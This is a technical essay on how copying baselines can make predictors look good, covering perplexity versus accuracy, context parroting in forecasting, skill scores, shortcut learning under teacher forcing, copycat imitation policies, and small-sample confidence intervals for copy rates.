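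−0.1 log₂ p − 0.9 log₂((1 − p)/9,999)

| Probability on the copied word | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 (no copying) | 10,000 |
| 0.10 | 5,500 |
| 0.50 | 8,000 |
| 0.90 | 32,000 |
| 0.99 | 251,000 |
| 1 | infinite |

The loss is lowest when p equals the actual success rate of 10 percent. When p is above about 62 percent, the loss is higher than it would be if the predictor ignored the copied word.

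The predictor in the second row is a full position copier under the earlier definition, since it always gives the copied word the highest probability. Its copy rate is 100 percent. Although it is wrong nine times out of ten, its perplexity is little more than half that of a uniform guess. A predictor can therefore nearly halve its perplexity by learning only how often the next word matches the word at one input position.

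Some words are more common than others, so a realistic baseline would start from word frequencies, mix in copying from each input position, and fit the mixing weights on the training text. Some of that copying may be reasonable, since some kinds of text are repetitive.

### Low perplexity does not guarantee right answers

In a long text, perplexity can also be low even when the model's answer is wrong. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* for a copying task, in which the model receives a string of zeros and ones followed by a stop symbol and has to reproduce the string.

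The proof concerns decoder-only Transformers, the usual design of large language models, whose position encodings meet a technical condition called compactness, as most common encodings do. At each step the model outputs its most probable symbol, and no symbol's probability may fall below a fixed minimum. Suppose the model correctly copies every prefix of some infinite string, giving each correct symbol a probability of at least 1 − γ, where γ is below one half. Then for every sufficiently large length there is another string that the model copies wrongly, even though its log-perplexity (the average loss per symbol) is at most slightly above −log(1 − γ). If the model copies the first string with complete certainty, the log-perplexity of the wrongly copied strings approaches zero as they get longer.

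Earlier work had shown that in such a model, changing one symbol of a very long input hardly changes the output probabilities. So if we flip one bit of a long string that the model copies well, the model will still output the original string and get that bit wrong. The penalty for this mistake is limited and is averaged over the whole string. Suppose the string has 1,000 bits, and the model gives the flipped bit a probability of 0.001 and each of the others 0.999. The perplexity is then 1.008, close to the perfect score of 1.

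Veličković and colleagues compared strings of zeros with strings of zeros ending in a one. They used a small Transformer trained on strings of up to 16 bits and Gemma 3 4B, a general language model from Google. As the strings got longer, the two perplexities became closer, while the probability of correctly copying the string ending in a one fell sharply. The Gemma results were noisier, partly because the model sometimes predicted an early end to its answer.

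The theorem shows that such strings exist, but not how common they are. It also depends on averaging over a long output, so it does not apply to a predictor that supplies one word per headline. Even for such a predictor, though, differences in confidence can make perplexity a misleading measure of accuracy. Suppose two predictors choose between two possible endings. One is right 90 percent of the time and always gives its choice a probability of 0.6. The other is right 80 percent of the time and always gives its choice a probability of 0.8. Their perplexities are 1.74 and 1.65, so the less accurate predictor has the better score.

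How often perplexity and accuracy disagree seems to depend on the test data. Veličković and colleagues trained a Transformer to tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones, and saved a version every 100 training steps. On new strings of the lengths used in training, versions with lower perplexity tended to be more accurate (a correlation of −0.94). On 128-bit strings, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate version had one of the worst perplexities. Tests on text unlike a predictor's training text should therefore report accuracy alongside perplexity.

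### Context parroting

A copying rule can also beat serious models outright. The best-known recent case comes from forecasting numbers, where the input is a series of measurements and the task is to continue it. Several companies and universities have trained large general models for this, which can continue a series they have never seen before. Zhang and Gilpin (2025), in *Context Parroting*, compared them with a rule that takes only a few lines of code:

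1. Take the last few values of the input.
2. Find the earlier stretch of the input that matches them most closely.
3. Copy whatever followed that stretch, and repeat the copied part if the forecast has to be longer.

This is the numerical version of predicting "Napthine" after "Premier" because "Napthine" followed "Premier" in an earlier sentence. It copies by matching, so it is not a position copier, but it does not model the system that produced the numbers.

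The main test used 135 chaotic systems, in which small errors grow exponentially. A system's Lyapunov time is the time it takes an error to grow by a factor of about 2.7. From each of 20 random starting points per system, each model received 512 values and predicted the next 300, which covered ten Lyapunov times. Parroting had lower errors than all six general models, and its forecasts also best reproduced the overall shape of each system's motion. In a version with very slight noise, its forecasts stayed valid for 2.17 Lyapunov times, compared with 1.68 for Chronos, the best of the four models in that comparison. Parroting also used about a millionth as much computation as Chronos.

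Zhang and Gilpin then tried four more complicated systems, two simulated and two measured. Here is the average absolute error over the first 50 steps:

| System | Parroting | Best general model |
|---|---|---|
| Turbulent flow | 0.403 | 0.382 (Moirai) |
| Heart recordings | 0.624 | 0.684 (Moirai) |
| Electronic circuits | 0.083 | 0.111 (Chronos) |
| Coupled oscillators | 0.004 | 0.004 (Moirai) |

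Results for turbulence and heart recordings varied so much between trials that the differences there mean little. Still, a rule that requires no training roughly matched or beat the best of six models on every system.

Longer inputs also made parroting more accurate, because they offer more stretches to choose from and so closer matches. For a system whose motion fills a two-dimensional surface, the distance to the best match shrinks as one over the square root of the input length. People had observed similar steady improvement in language models that forecast such systems. Copying can produce the same curve, so the improvement alone doesn't show that a model is working out the system's laws.

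Zhang and Gilpin conclude that a model which cannot beat parroting has arguably failed to learn the underlying physics. That seems right as a minimum requirement. They offer parroting as a baseline, not as a replacement for the models, and they acknowledge its limits. Chronos did better than parroting on short inputs, so although it often parrots, it must also do something else. Parroting also assumes that the system keeps behaving as it did before. In *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*, Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025) show this assumption failing for a wave that grows and then shrinks. The latest values resemble some from the beginning, so parroting would copy the growth that followed them, even though the wave is now shrinking.

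Later work has mostly accepted the baseline and argued about what it misses. Hemmer, Plaswig and Durstewitz (2026), in *A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems*, show that parroting is a special case of a slightly richer rule:

next value = what followed the nearest match + α × (current value − nearest match)

With α = 0 this is parroting. They prove that parroting always ends in a repeating cycle and so can never produce true chaos, while values of α above 1 can. Zhang and Gilpin had already acknowledged that their forecasts are periodic, but argued that a long enough copied stretch looks chaotic on any practical measurement. Both points are correct, and which matters more depends on whether the user wants a forecast or a model of the system.

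The choice of score matters a great deal. Hemmer and colleagues fitted the richer rule, which has a second adjustable number, to 54 test systems twice, once to minimise next-step error and once to match long-run behaviour. They then compared how fast small errors grow in the fitted rule and in the real system. The correlation between the two growth rates was 0.18 after the first fitting and 0.90 after the second. With α fixed in advance at 1.006, the rule performed about as well as models trained separately on each system, so it is now arguably a better yardstick than parroting.

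In *Noise Titration*, Wang (2026) tested newer general models on systems that change partway through, after which old patterns no longer help predict what comes next. On one such system, Chronos-2 had a squared error of 42.6, against 3.77 for Wang's own model, Fern. Wang considers this consistent with parroting. The evidence is indirect, because Wang's comparison did not include the parroting rule itself, and Fern had the advantage of training on the tested systems. Chronos-2 also did much worse than Fern on the unchanged version of the same system (54.9 against 1.34), so the change cannot fully explain the gap.

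### Measuring skill from the best trivial predictor

Forecasters have a standard way to build a trivial predictor into the score. A skill score measures how much of the baseline's error the model removes:

skill = 1 − (model's loss / baseline's loss)

Skill is 0 for a model that only matches the baseline, 1 for a perfect model and negative for a model that does worse than the baseline. In fev-bench, a set of forecasting tasks, the baseline repeats the value from one season earlier, such as the same hour yesterday. *t0* (2026) reports a skill of 42.2 percent on fev-bench for the model t0-alpha, after averaging the loss ratios over 100 tasks.

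The result depends heavily on the baseline. *fev-bench* (2025) notes that the score is not symmetric. If model A has half the loss of model B, A's skill relative to B is 50 percent, while B's skill relative to A is −100 percent.

A perfect cosine similarity is 1, so we can use the distance from 1 as the loss. Suppose an evolved headline formula scores 0.42, and m is 0.50 as in the second column of the earlier table.

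| Baseline | Baseline's score | Formula's skill |
|---|---|---|
| Random vector | 0.00 | 42% |
| Copy of one input word | 0.25 | 23% |
| Average of the five input words | 0.40 | 3% |
| Constant | 0.50 | −16% |

The first two rows correspond to the comparisons in the headline study, and the formula looks good in both. But it does worse than the constant, which is the best trivial predictor.

The lowest achievable log loss is usually unknown, so it is simpler to subtract the model's loss from the copier's. In the example with 10,000 equally likely words, a model with a perplexity of 5,000 has a loss one bit per word lower than a uniform guess, but only 0.14 bits lower than the best copying mixture.

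*WhatIf-Bench* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) shows why the usual baseline may be too weak. It tests models on forecasting how simulated systems, such as power grids and water networks, respond when someone changes their settings. Its baseline repeats the last value, so it is a position copier for numbers. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, two general language models, had the highest skill, at 72.5 and 70 percent. But skill across all the models ranged from 48 to 85 percent when the new settings repeated an earlier event, and from −7 to 50 percent when they went beyond anything in the input.

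When an earlier event repeats, a model can do well by finding that event and copying the response. The last-value baseline cannot do this, so the skill score includes everything the model gains by copying. A parroting baseline would show how much of the 48 to 85 percent remains after accounting for copying.

For a next-word predictor that outputs vectors, the candidates should include a copier for each position, the best constant and the plain average. A weighted sum of the input vectors plus a constant, with the weights fitted on the training text, is also worth including because it can reproduce all the others and takes less than a second to fit. It treats "tax" and "gun" the same way except that their vectors differ, so a predictor that has learned how particular words combine should beat it on held-out text.

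## Why evolution and training settle on copying, and what prevents it

A search can get stuck on copying because the rule is easy to find, because there are too few examples to learn anything better, because training reveals most of the answer, or because the right answer rarely differs from the one before it. The remedy depends on which of these is the cause.

### Copying is easy to find

A single leaf such as w₁ is a copier, so a random first generation of 500 formulas will usually contain some copiers. Slightly larger formulas can also be copiers. For example, the sum w₁ + w₁, rescaled to length 1, is w₁ again.

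Under the headline study's fitness measure, though, the search should move past copying one input word to averaging several, which scores higher by the estimate in the previous section. If two words of the same headline have an average cosine of 0.35, the expected scores are as follows.

| Input words averaged | Average cosine with the next word |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.49 |
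| 5 | 0.51 |

Each added word raises fitness a little, so the search can move from one word to a sum of all five in small steps. The published formulas mostly add the five words together and seem to have been built this way. On this account, the search found the easiest way to raise fitness, and the copying in 100 dimensions appeared only at the decoding step.

Getting beyond a sum is much harder. A formula that responds properly to "tax" after "call for" probably needs several new parts that are useless, or even harmful, until all are in place. Suppose each change turns up in one child in 100, independently of the others, and none helps alone. A run of 100,000 evaluations, as in the headline study, would produce a given change about 1,000 times and a given pair about ten times. A given set of three would appear about once in ten runs. The real odds are better if a useless change can survive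 until the others arrive, and worse if it lowers fitness in the meantime.

This argument rests on how the search works, and it can be tested. Recording the copy rate of the best formula in every generation would show whether copying is there from the start and whether it ever begins to fall.

### Evolution can get further

If evolution as such led to copying, it should also fail with other kinds of program. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, used it to train a neural network that predicts text one character at a time. Their method, an evolution strategy, changes the network's weights and leaves its layout alone. Each step works like this:

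1. Make many copies of the network, each with a small random change to its weights.
2. Score every copy on the same text.
3. Add up the random changes, each multiplied by its score, and move the weights a little in the resulting direction.

Storing a separate change for every weight in every copy would take too much memory and time. Sarkar and colleagues instead build each change to a table of weights by multiplying two thin tables. For a table of 256 by 256 weights, a change takes as few as 512 numbers rather than 65,536. This let them use populations of up to 1,048,576 copies on a single graphics processor, compared with a maximum of 1,440 in an influential earlier study.

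The network had six layers and stored its weights as small integers, which makes gradient training awkward. Its best test loss was 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a Transformer of the same depth and width trained by plain gradient descent with the same batch size. These losses are equivalent to choosing among 10.6 and 12.0 equally likely bytes, out of a possible 256. Neither is good by the standards of large language models, but a rule that copied the character at one fixed distance would do far worse, because two characters a fixed distance apart usually differ.

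With a population of only two copies per step, the network did much worse on the same amount of text than with larger populations. But training with the largest population took about 180 times as many processor hours as training the Transformer with gradients.

Sarkar and colleagues also prove that as the number of weights grows, the average step approaches the one gradient training would take, provided the random changes shrink fast enough. This is why the method can work even if no single copy contains the whole improvement: averaging over a million slightly different copies gives the direction. Genetic programming doesn't average in this way. It keeps or discards whole formulas, so if an improvement needs three changes, one formula must contain all three.

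The result therefore shows that evolution does not always lead to copying. It gives little evidence about whether larger populations would have kept the headline formulas from copying, because Sarkar and colleagues chose a layout suited to language and evolved only its weights, while the headline search also had to find the layout.

### Too few examples to learn from the words

A model has more to learn when its rule depends on what the words are than when it depends only on their positions. *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model* (Cui, Behrens and colleagues, 2024) calculates when this difference determines which rule fits the training data best.

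Their model is a single attention layer, the component that Transformers use to combine words. For each word, the layer computes a weighted average of the vectors of all the words in the sentence. In the case they study most closely, a sentence has two words, each a random vector in D dimensions. The layer adds a fixed position vector to each word, and the vector for the second position is the exact opposite of the one for the first. All it learns is a single vector q. The score between words i and j is

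sᵢⱼ = (q · (xᵢ + pᵢ)) (q · (xⱼ + pⱼ)) / D

where x stands for a word and p for its position vector. A standard function, softmax, turns the scores for each word into positive weights that add up to 1.

A second layer, the teacher, produces the correct outputs. In the main example, 70 percent of the teacher's weighting depends on the words, through a similar formula with a hidden vector q* and no position vectors. The other 30 percent comes from a fixed table that gives 0.6 to the word itself and 0.4 to the other word, whatever the words are.

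Cui and colleagues found two solutions for the learner:

- **Positional.** The vector q lines up partly with the position vectors and not at all with q*. Since the two position vectors are opposites, they raise the score between a word and itself and lower the score between the two words. Each word therefore tends to give itself the larger weight, much as in the teacher's fixed table.
- **Semantic.** The vector q lines up partly with q* and not at all with the position vectors, so the weights depend on the words.

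The positional solution has the lower training loss when the number of training examples per dimension is below a critical ratio, and the semantic solution has the lower loss above it. Test error drops noticeably at the switch. The critical ratio is higher when more of the teacher's weighting comes from the fixed table, because the part that depends on the words is then harder to detect. The switch probably happens because the position vectors are the same in every sentence, whereas finding q* means estimating D numbers from limited examples.

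Below the critical ratio, where there is too little data, the attention layer also does worse than a much simpler rule, a table of four weights that is the same for every sentence. The table can use only the positions of words, not the words themselves, but its four weights are easy to estimate, and they converge to the teacher's average weights. The attention layer outperforms the table only above a second threshold, which was at least as high as the first in every setting that Cui and colleagues tried.

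The theory predicts which solution has the lowest loss, but training may not reach it. In simulations with 1,000 dimensions, gradient descent agreed well with the theory when it started close to that solution. But starting close to the semantic solution requires knowing q*, which the learner is supposed to find. From random starting points, training could end in either solution or get stuck somewhere else. The theory also assumes random words, a single layer and a very large number of dimensions.

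The headline study is at most an analogy for this. Each run used 2,672 headlines, which is 267 per dimension in 10 dimensions and 27 in 100, and the copying appeared where there were fewest headlines per dimension. But the headline formulas have no numbers to estimate for each dimension, and the best ones for 10 and 100 dimensions were equally long. The decoder could also produce the same pattern without any shortage of data.

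Training on more headlines would distinguish between the two explanations, and the collection has enough for training sets dozens of times larger. As the training set grows, copying in 100 dimensions should become rarer if a shortage of examples caused it, but should change little if the decoder did.

### When training reveals most of the answer

More data does not help if the training examples themselves reveal the answer. Teacher forcing can reveal it by showing the model the true earlier words of the answer. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) designed a puzzle to show this effect.

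The puzzle uses a path-star graph, in which several separate paths lead out from one central point. Here is a small one with three paths:

- 7 → 12 → 40 → 3
- 7 → 25 → 8 → 61
- 7 → 19 → 54 → 33

The model receives a shuffled list of single links, such as 8 → 61, 7 → 12 and 54 → 33, followed by the start, 7, and a goal, say 61. It has to output the path 7, 25, 8, 61.

An easy way to solve this is to work backwards from 61. The only link to 61 comes from 8, and the only link to 8 comes from 25, which is next to the start. Reversing these steps gives the answer.

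Under teacher forcing, the model can get most of the answer without any of this. When it has to predict the third number, its input already contains the true second number, 25. It can find the link that begins with 25 and copy the number at the other end, 8. The same lookup then gives 61 after 8. This rule, which also predicts "Napthine" after "Premier", copies by matching rather than by position. It fails only for the second number, because three links begin with 7.

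Bachmann and Nagarajan call the lookup the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to involuntary cues from its trainer. In this example, a model that guesses the first step and uses the lookup for the rest gets 78 percent of the numbers after the start right when its input contains the true earlier numbers. When it relies on its own earlier predictions instead, it finds the right path one time in three.

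They trained three models on 200,000 graphs each: a small Transformer, the pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, a network with a different design. The test graphs had the same shape as the training graphs but new numbers. On graphs with d paths, the models found the right one about 1/d of the time, which is the rate expected from guessing. With five paths, their accuracy was between 19 and 20 percent.

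To check for the cheat, Bachmann and Nagarajan gave each model a random first step, which was often wrong, and let it continue. On graphs with up to ten paths, the models followed the chosen path to its end 96 to 100 percent of the time, whether or not it led to the goal.

The models never learned the first step because, once the lookup handled the later numbers, errors on those numbers no longer pushed them towards the backward solution. Only errors on the first step still did, and reducing those errors meant chaining several operations, with no benefit from a partly correct chain. If there are ten candidate operations at each of four stages, only one of the 10,000 possible chains helps. Gradient training has the same difficulty with simultaneous changes here as the evolved formula did. In a separate experiment, GPT-2 Large had to predict only the first step, and it still did no better than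 chance.

### Hiding the answer, or reversing it

Bachmann and Nagarajan tried two remedies. In teacherless training, a meaningless symbol replaces every earlier number of the answer, so the model has to work out the whole path from the list of links. In reversed training, the model outputs the path from the goal back to the start, and each step then has only one possible continuation. These are the results for GPT-2 Large, in percent of paths completely right:

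| Paths × length | Chance | Standard | Teacherless | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 5 | 50 | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 × 20 | 50 | 49.2 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| 5 × 5 | 20 | 19.4 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| 10 × 5 | 10 | 10.3 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
| 20 × 5 | 5 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 99.9 |

When teacherless training worked, the model solved the task almost perfectly. It learned the last numbers of the path first, which suggests that it had found the backward solution. But teacherless training often made the task too hard to learn. The small Transformer learned only the easiest graph with it, and Mamba learned none. Reversal was more reliable. It failed only on graphs with 20 paths, and only for the two models without pretraining.

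Reversal depends on knowing in advance which direction is easy. Ordinary text has no easy direction, and work cited by Bachmann and Nagarajan found that reversing natural language made perplexity worse. They suspect that something like the cheat also affects story writing, where an author must plan the ending before writing the beginning. They did not test this, and they say it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text.

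### Whether models can learn the path puzzle after all

Later work has confirmed the failure in its original form and found many ways around it. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, trained very small Transformers on a constant supply of new graphs. They still failed on the standard puzzle, but each of these changes let them learn at least the smaller graphs:

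- hiding some of the true earlier numbers, or replacing them with random ones
- training the model at each step to rank all the remaining numbers of the path, nearest first
- training on branching trees and testing on plain paths
- naming any number on the right path as the goal, instead of always the last one
- mixing paths of different lengths

The last two changes leave the cheat fully available, so preventing it cannot be essential. According to Frydenlund, all the successful changes work by giving the model easier versions of the same problem. If the goal is only two steps from the start, the model needs a chain of two operations, and it can build longer chains from there. The original puzzle has no such intermediate stages.

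Frydenlund concludes that the puzzle is too fragile to support broad claims about next-word training. That seems fair, but the remedies are also fragile, and they worked less often as the graphs grew. When Frydenlund varied the goal under conditions close to the original, with a fixed set of training graphs, only 3 of 20 attempts succeeded.

Another approach keeps the original 200,000 graphs and adds a second objective. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) trains a Transformer to predict both the next word and, using a small extra network, its own next internal state. This is meant to make each state summarise everything needed to predict what follows. The model solved close to 100 percent of the puzzles on all three graph shapes tested, the largest with seven paths. Rival methods that predict several words ahead failed on at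 least one shape.

Teoh and colleagues also trained models with 1.3 billion weights on ordinary web text. The best version of their method averaged 59.21 percent on a set of standard tests, compared with 58.82 for plain next-word training, and its perplexity was slightly worse (10.88 against 10.52). Their training objective had raised scores on the path puzzle from guessing to near-perfect, but it barely changed the results on language. Most ordinary text may contain few words that depend so completely on a later one.

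The outcome also depends on whether the graph is listed in the input or memorised in the model's weights. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) trained models to memorise the links of one fixed graph with up to 50,000 points. It also trained them to find paths to some of the goals. The models could then predict the first step towards the other goals, in some cases with 100 percent accuracy, even when the path training covered only first steps.

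This should have been nearly impossible by the earlier argument, since the paths took 6 to 10 steps. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that the models had learned similar vectors for points on the same path, much as word2vec gives similar vectors to words with similar neighbours. The right first step is then the point next to the start whose vector is closest to the goal's, which takes one comparison to find instead of a long chain. The models still failed when the list of links was in the input, as in the original puzzle.

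Revealed answers cannot explain the headline formulas, because those formulas predict a single word and never receive any part of it. Revealed answers matter for predictors that learn from longer answers, which can have a good average score per word yet fail completely on the one word that required planning.

### When the next answer is usually the same as the last

Copying also scores well when the right answer seldom changes. The clearest evidence comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to control a car or a robot by predicting what an expert would do next.

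*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car at a red light. The expert driver brakes until the light turns green and then accelerates. A program that always repeats the expert's previous action is right at every moment except when the light changes, but if it controls the car itself, it never drives off.

Wen and colleagues call this the copycat problem. They expect it when successive actions are strongly correlated and the program can infer the previous action from its input. Two successive camera images are often enough, because they show how the car has just moved. This may explain why, in earlier studies, giving a program more past images improved its predictions of the expert's actions on held-out recordings but made it worse at driving. Overfitting would not explain this, because it would have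 made the held-out predictions worse too.

To expose the problem, they let trained programs control six simulated robots, then trained a small network to predict each action from only the previous nine. They did the same for the expert. If a program mostly repeats itself, its actions should be easier to predict than the expert's, and this was true for all six robots. The prediction error was an eighth of the error for the expert on the one-legged Hopper, and about a fortieth on the Humanoid. The programs whose actions were most predictable also tended to perform worst. Some of those controlling the Half-Cheetah, a two-legged runner, never started to move.

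To prevent copying, Wen and colleagues propose adding a separate network during training. One part of the program condenses the recent observations into a short list of numbers, and another part chooses the action from that list. The added network learns to recover the previous action from the same list, while the part that condenses the observations learns to make this as hard as possible.

The previous action often resembles the correct current one, so removing all trace of it would also remove useful information. The opponent therefore also receives the correct current action. This already reveals what the two actions have in common, so the program gains nothing by hiding it. A further penalty limits unnecessary information in the list.

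These are the average rewards the programs earned when controlling the robots:

| Robot | Latest observation only | Last two observations | Last two, with the remedy | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,300 | 1,750 | 2,150 | 2,348 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 4,963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −54 | −10 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,428 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,336 |

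The remedy helped every time, though the Humanoid still performed far worse than its expert. Withholding the earlier observation also prevents copying, but the program lacks information it needs, such as how fast the robot is moving. For most of the robots, randomly blanking out parts of the earlier observation worked less well than leaving it intact.

Another remedy is to let the program act, ask the expert what it should have done in the situations it reached, and train on the answers. With 1,000 such questions, this method scored 2,170 on Walker2d, well above the 1,296 in the table, but it requires an available expert.

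On Hopper, the version with the opponent but without the further penalty earned a reward of 683, more than twice that of ordinary imitation, even though its error in predicting the expert's next action was more than ten times as large. Anyone who compared the two programs only by prediction error would have chosen ordinary imitation, the one that copies.

Wen and colleagues report that their method helped less when the input consisted of images. In *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022) used a simpler method for images, splitting the program into two parts. The first part receives the past images and learns to predict only the change from the previous action to the current one. The second part receives the latest image and what the first part has extracted, then chooses the action. This method performed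 better than the earlier remedies in a driving simulator and on simulated robots.

With the new target, the previous action is no longer a good prediction, so the first part gains little from storing it and can use its limited capacity for whatever signals that a change is coming. The new target does not penalize copying directly, because under squared error, always predicting "no change" is exactly as wrong as always repeating the last action.

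The next word in a text is seldom the same as the previous one, unlike the next action in driving. But cosine similarity gives partial credit for a related word, so it still rewards copying. One remedy for language models is to train without rewarding repeated word pairs.

For the headline formulas, the equivalent of predicting the change would be to fit a weighted sum of the five input vectors to the sixth word's vector, as in the baseline suggested earlier, and evolve formulas to predict what is left after subtracting that sum. Copies and sums of the input words would score about zero on this target, so a formula could raise its fitness only by using the words in some other way. The extra step would add almost no computation to a run. The final prediction would be the fitted sum plus the formula's correction, and it would still need checking for copies after decoding.

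## Detecting a copier with a small held-out sample

Anyone who can run a predictor on new text can usually find out within an hour whether it copies the word at a given input position, by printing about 50 outputs and counting the matches. Statistics then show how far to trust the count and which questions need a larger sample.

### What to do, in order

1. Decide on a sample size, and draw that many items at random from text the predictor did not train on.
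2. Turn off any rule that stops the decoder from returning input words, then run the predictor on each item.
3. Print every input beside its output and the true next word, and read the list.
4. For each input position, count the copies and work out the copy rate.
5. For each position, count how often the true next word equals the word at that position. This is the base rate.
6. Put an exact 95 percent confidence interval around each copy rate.
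7. If the idea of copying came from reading the list, draw a fresh sample and count again.

The sample has to be random because the text in a file is usually in some order. The first 50 headlines in a file sorted by date may all come from the same few days and cover the same stories.

Reading the list of inputs and predictions comes before counting because it can reveal patterns that nobody planned to count, such as the same answer to every input. If the predictor copies the first word, the list shows "Greens" next to "Greens renew call for tax" and "Petition" next to "Petition urges probe into abattoir", and most readers will notice by the fifth line.

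The base rate is how often the text itself repeats words. It doesn't depend on the predictor, so one can count it over all the available text. It is close to zero in six-word headlines but would be much higher in song lyrics, where a good predictor would repeat words too.

A model that copies more often than the base rate may still be making the best available guess. In the earlier example with 10,000 equally likely words, the copied word was right only one time in ten, but no other single guess would have been right more often. This does not hold for headlines, where many words are more likely endings than a repeat of the first word.

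### Why 50 items can be enough

Each copied word is strong evidence by itself. Suppose the true next word repeats the first word in 1.2 percent of headlines, and a predictor returns the first word at the same rate. It would then produce five or more copies in about one of every 3,000 samples of 50 headlines, while a real copier produces 45 or 50 copies in a single sample.

A difference in mean score is much harder to see, because scores vary a lot from item to item. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of items needed to compare two models on the same test. When each model gives one fixed answer per item, it comes to

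n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

Here δ is the difference to be detected, and σ is the standard deviation of the per-item score differences between the two models. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of size δ.

If a new formula raises mean cosine similarity by 0.02 and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.2, detecting the gain takes about 785 items. With 50 items, the smallest gain detectable with the same reliability is 0.08.

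Larger differences take fewer items to detect. By the earlier estimate, averaging the five input words scores 0.16 higher than copying one of them, and about a dozen items would be enough to detect that gap if the standard deviation is the same. But a gap in mean score doesn't show that the lower-scoring predictor is copying, so someone still has to look at its outputs.

### An exact interval for the copy rate

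A 95 percent confidence interval comes from a method whose intervals contain the true rate in about 95 percent of samples. The exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval contains it in at least 95 percent of samples, whatever the true rate and sample size. Its lower limit is the copy rate at which a count at least as high as the one observed would occur 2.5 percent of the time, and its upper limit is the rate at which a count at least as low would occur equally often.

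Let p be the share of such inputs on which the predictor copies. If all 50 outputs are copies, the lower limit of the 95 percent confidence interval for p solves p⁵⁰ = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.929.

Two other methods are common. The normal approximation takes the observed rate p and adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). The Wilson interval starts from a similar approximation but moves the centre towards 50 percent, most strongly in small samples. Here are all three for a sample of 50, in percent:

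| Copies | Normal | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 to 100 | 92.9 to 100 | 92.9 to 100 |
| 45 | 81.7 to 98.3 | 78.6 to 95.7 | 78.2 to 96.7 |
| 25 | 36.1 to 63.9 | 36.6 to 63.4 | 35.5 to 64.5 |
| 1 | −1.9 to 5.9 | 0.4 to 10.5 | 0.1 to 10.6 |

The choice of confidence interval hardly matters when the copy rate is in the middle of the range. The normal approximation is unreliable near 0% and 100%, where non-copiers and copiers lie. For a model that copies in 50 of 50 examples, it gives an interval of zero width, as if the rate were known exactly. For a model that copies once in 50, the interval includes negative rates.

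If a predictor's true copy rate is 98 percent, more than a third of samples of 50 will contain nothing but copies. For those samples, the normal interval is a single point at 100 percent, which misses the true rate. Across all samples of 50, the normal interval contains the true rate 64 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for the Wilson interval and 98 percent for the exact interval.

Fifty items give only a rough estimate of the rate. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, calculates the sample sizes needed for a given precision, using a close relative of the Wilson interval. For a rate near 90 percent, a precision of ±10 percentage points requires 40 items, ±5 requires 145, and ±2.5 requires 562. A precision of ±10 points is usually enough to decide whether a predictor copies.

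### The argument over error bars on small tests

Miller's main concern was that developers of language models reported test scores with no error bars at all. The proposed remedy was the normal approximation, together with an adjustment for related questions and item-by-item comparison of models. Miller considered bootstrapping unnecessary in most cases. (Bootstrapping estimates uncertainty by drawing many new samples, with replacement, from the items one already has.)

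Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object to the normal approximation for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies that approximation for large samples. They drew 100 values for a model's true accuracy, evenly spread between 0 and 1, and for each value simulated 200 tests at each size (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). Even with 100 questions, the 95 percent normal intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5 percent of the time. Bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95 percent. On a real test of 20 questions, some normal intervals had zero width and others went beyond the possible range.

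The disagreement is narrower than the title suggests. Miller was thinking of large tests and recommended at least 1,000 questions for new ones, and Bowyer and colleagues accept that the normal approximation works with thousands. For a sample of 50, their criticism is right, and Anglin's simulations support it. With fewer than 50 items and a high true rate, intervals based on the normal approximation often contained the true rate less than 90 percent of the time, and sometimes 60 percent or less.

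Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval, or a Bayesian one that starts by treating all rates as equally likely, to the exact interval, which tends to be wider than necessary. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) ran simulations with 15 to 100 items and also recommends the Wilson interval for a single proportion. The paper strongly advises against bootstrap intervals at these sizes.

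These recommendations suit accuracies spread over the whole range. Copy rates tend to be near 0 or 1, where the Wilson interval can contain the true rate less than 95 percent of the time, as in the example above. Using the exact interval there has little downside. After 50 copies in 50 trials the two intervals are practically the same, so the exact interval seems the better default for this purpose.

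Comparing the copy rates of two predictors on the same items requires a method for paired yes-or-no outcomes. Bowyer and colleagues propose a Bayesian method. Arawjo found that an older method by Bonett and Price had better worst-case coverage, controlled false alarms better and ran much faster.

### Checking five positions in six predictors

Evolving one predictor for each of six vector dimensions, with five input words each, gives 30 copy rates to check. Each exact interval can miss the true rate up to 5 percent of the time. If the misses were independent, the chance of at least one miss among the 30 intervals could reach 79 percent.

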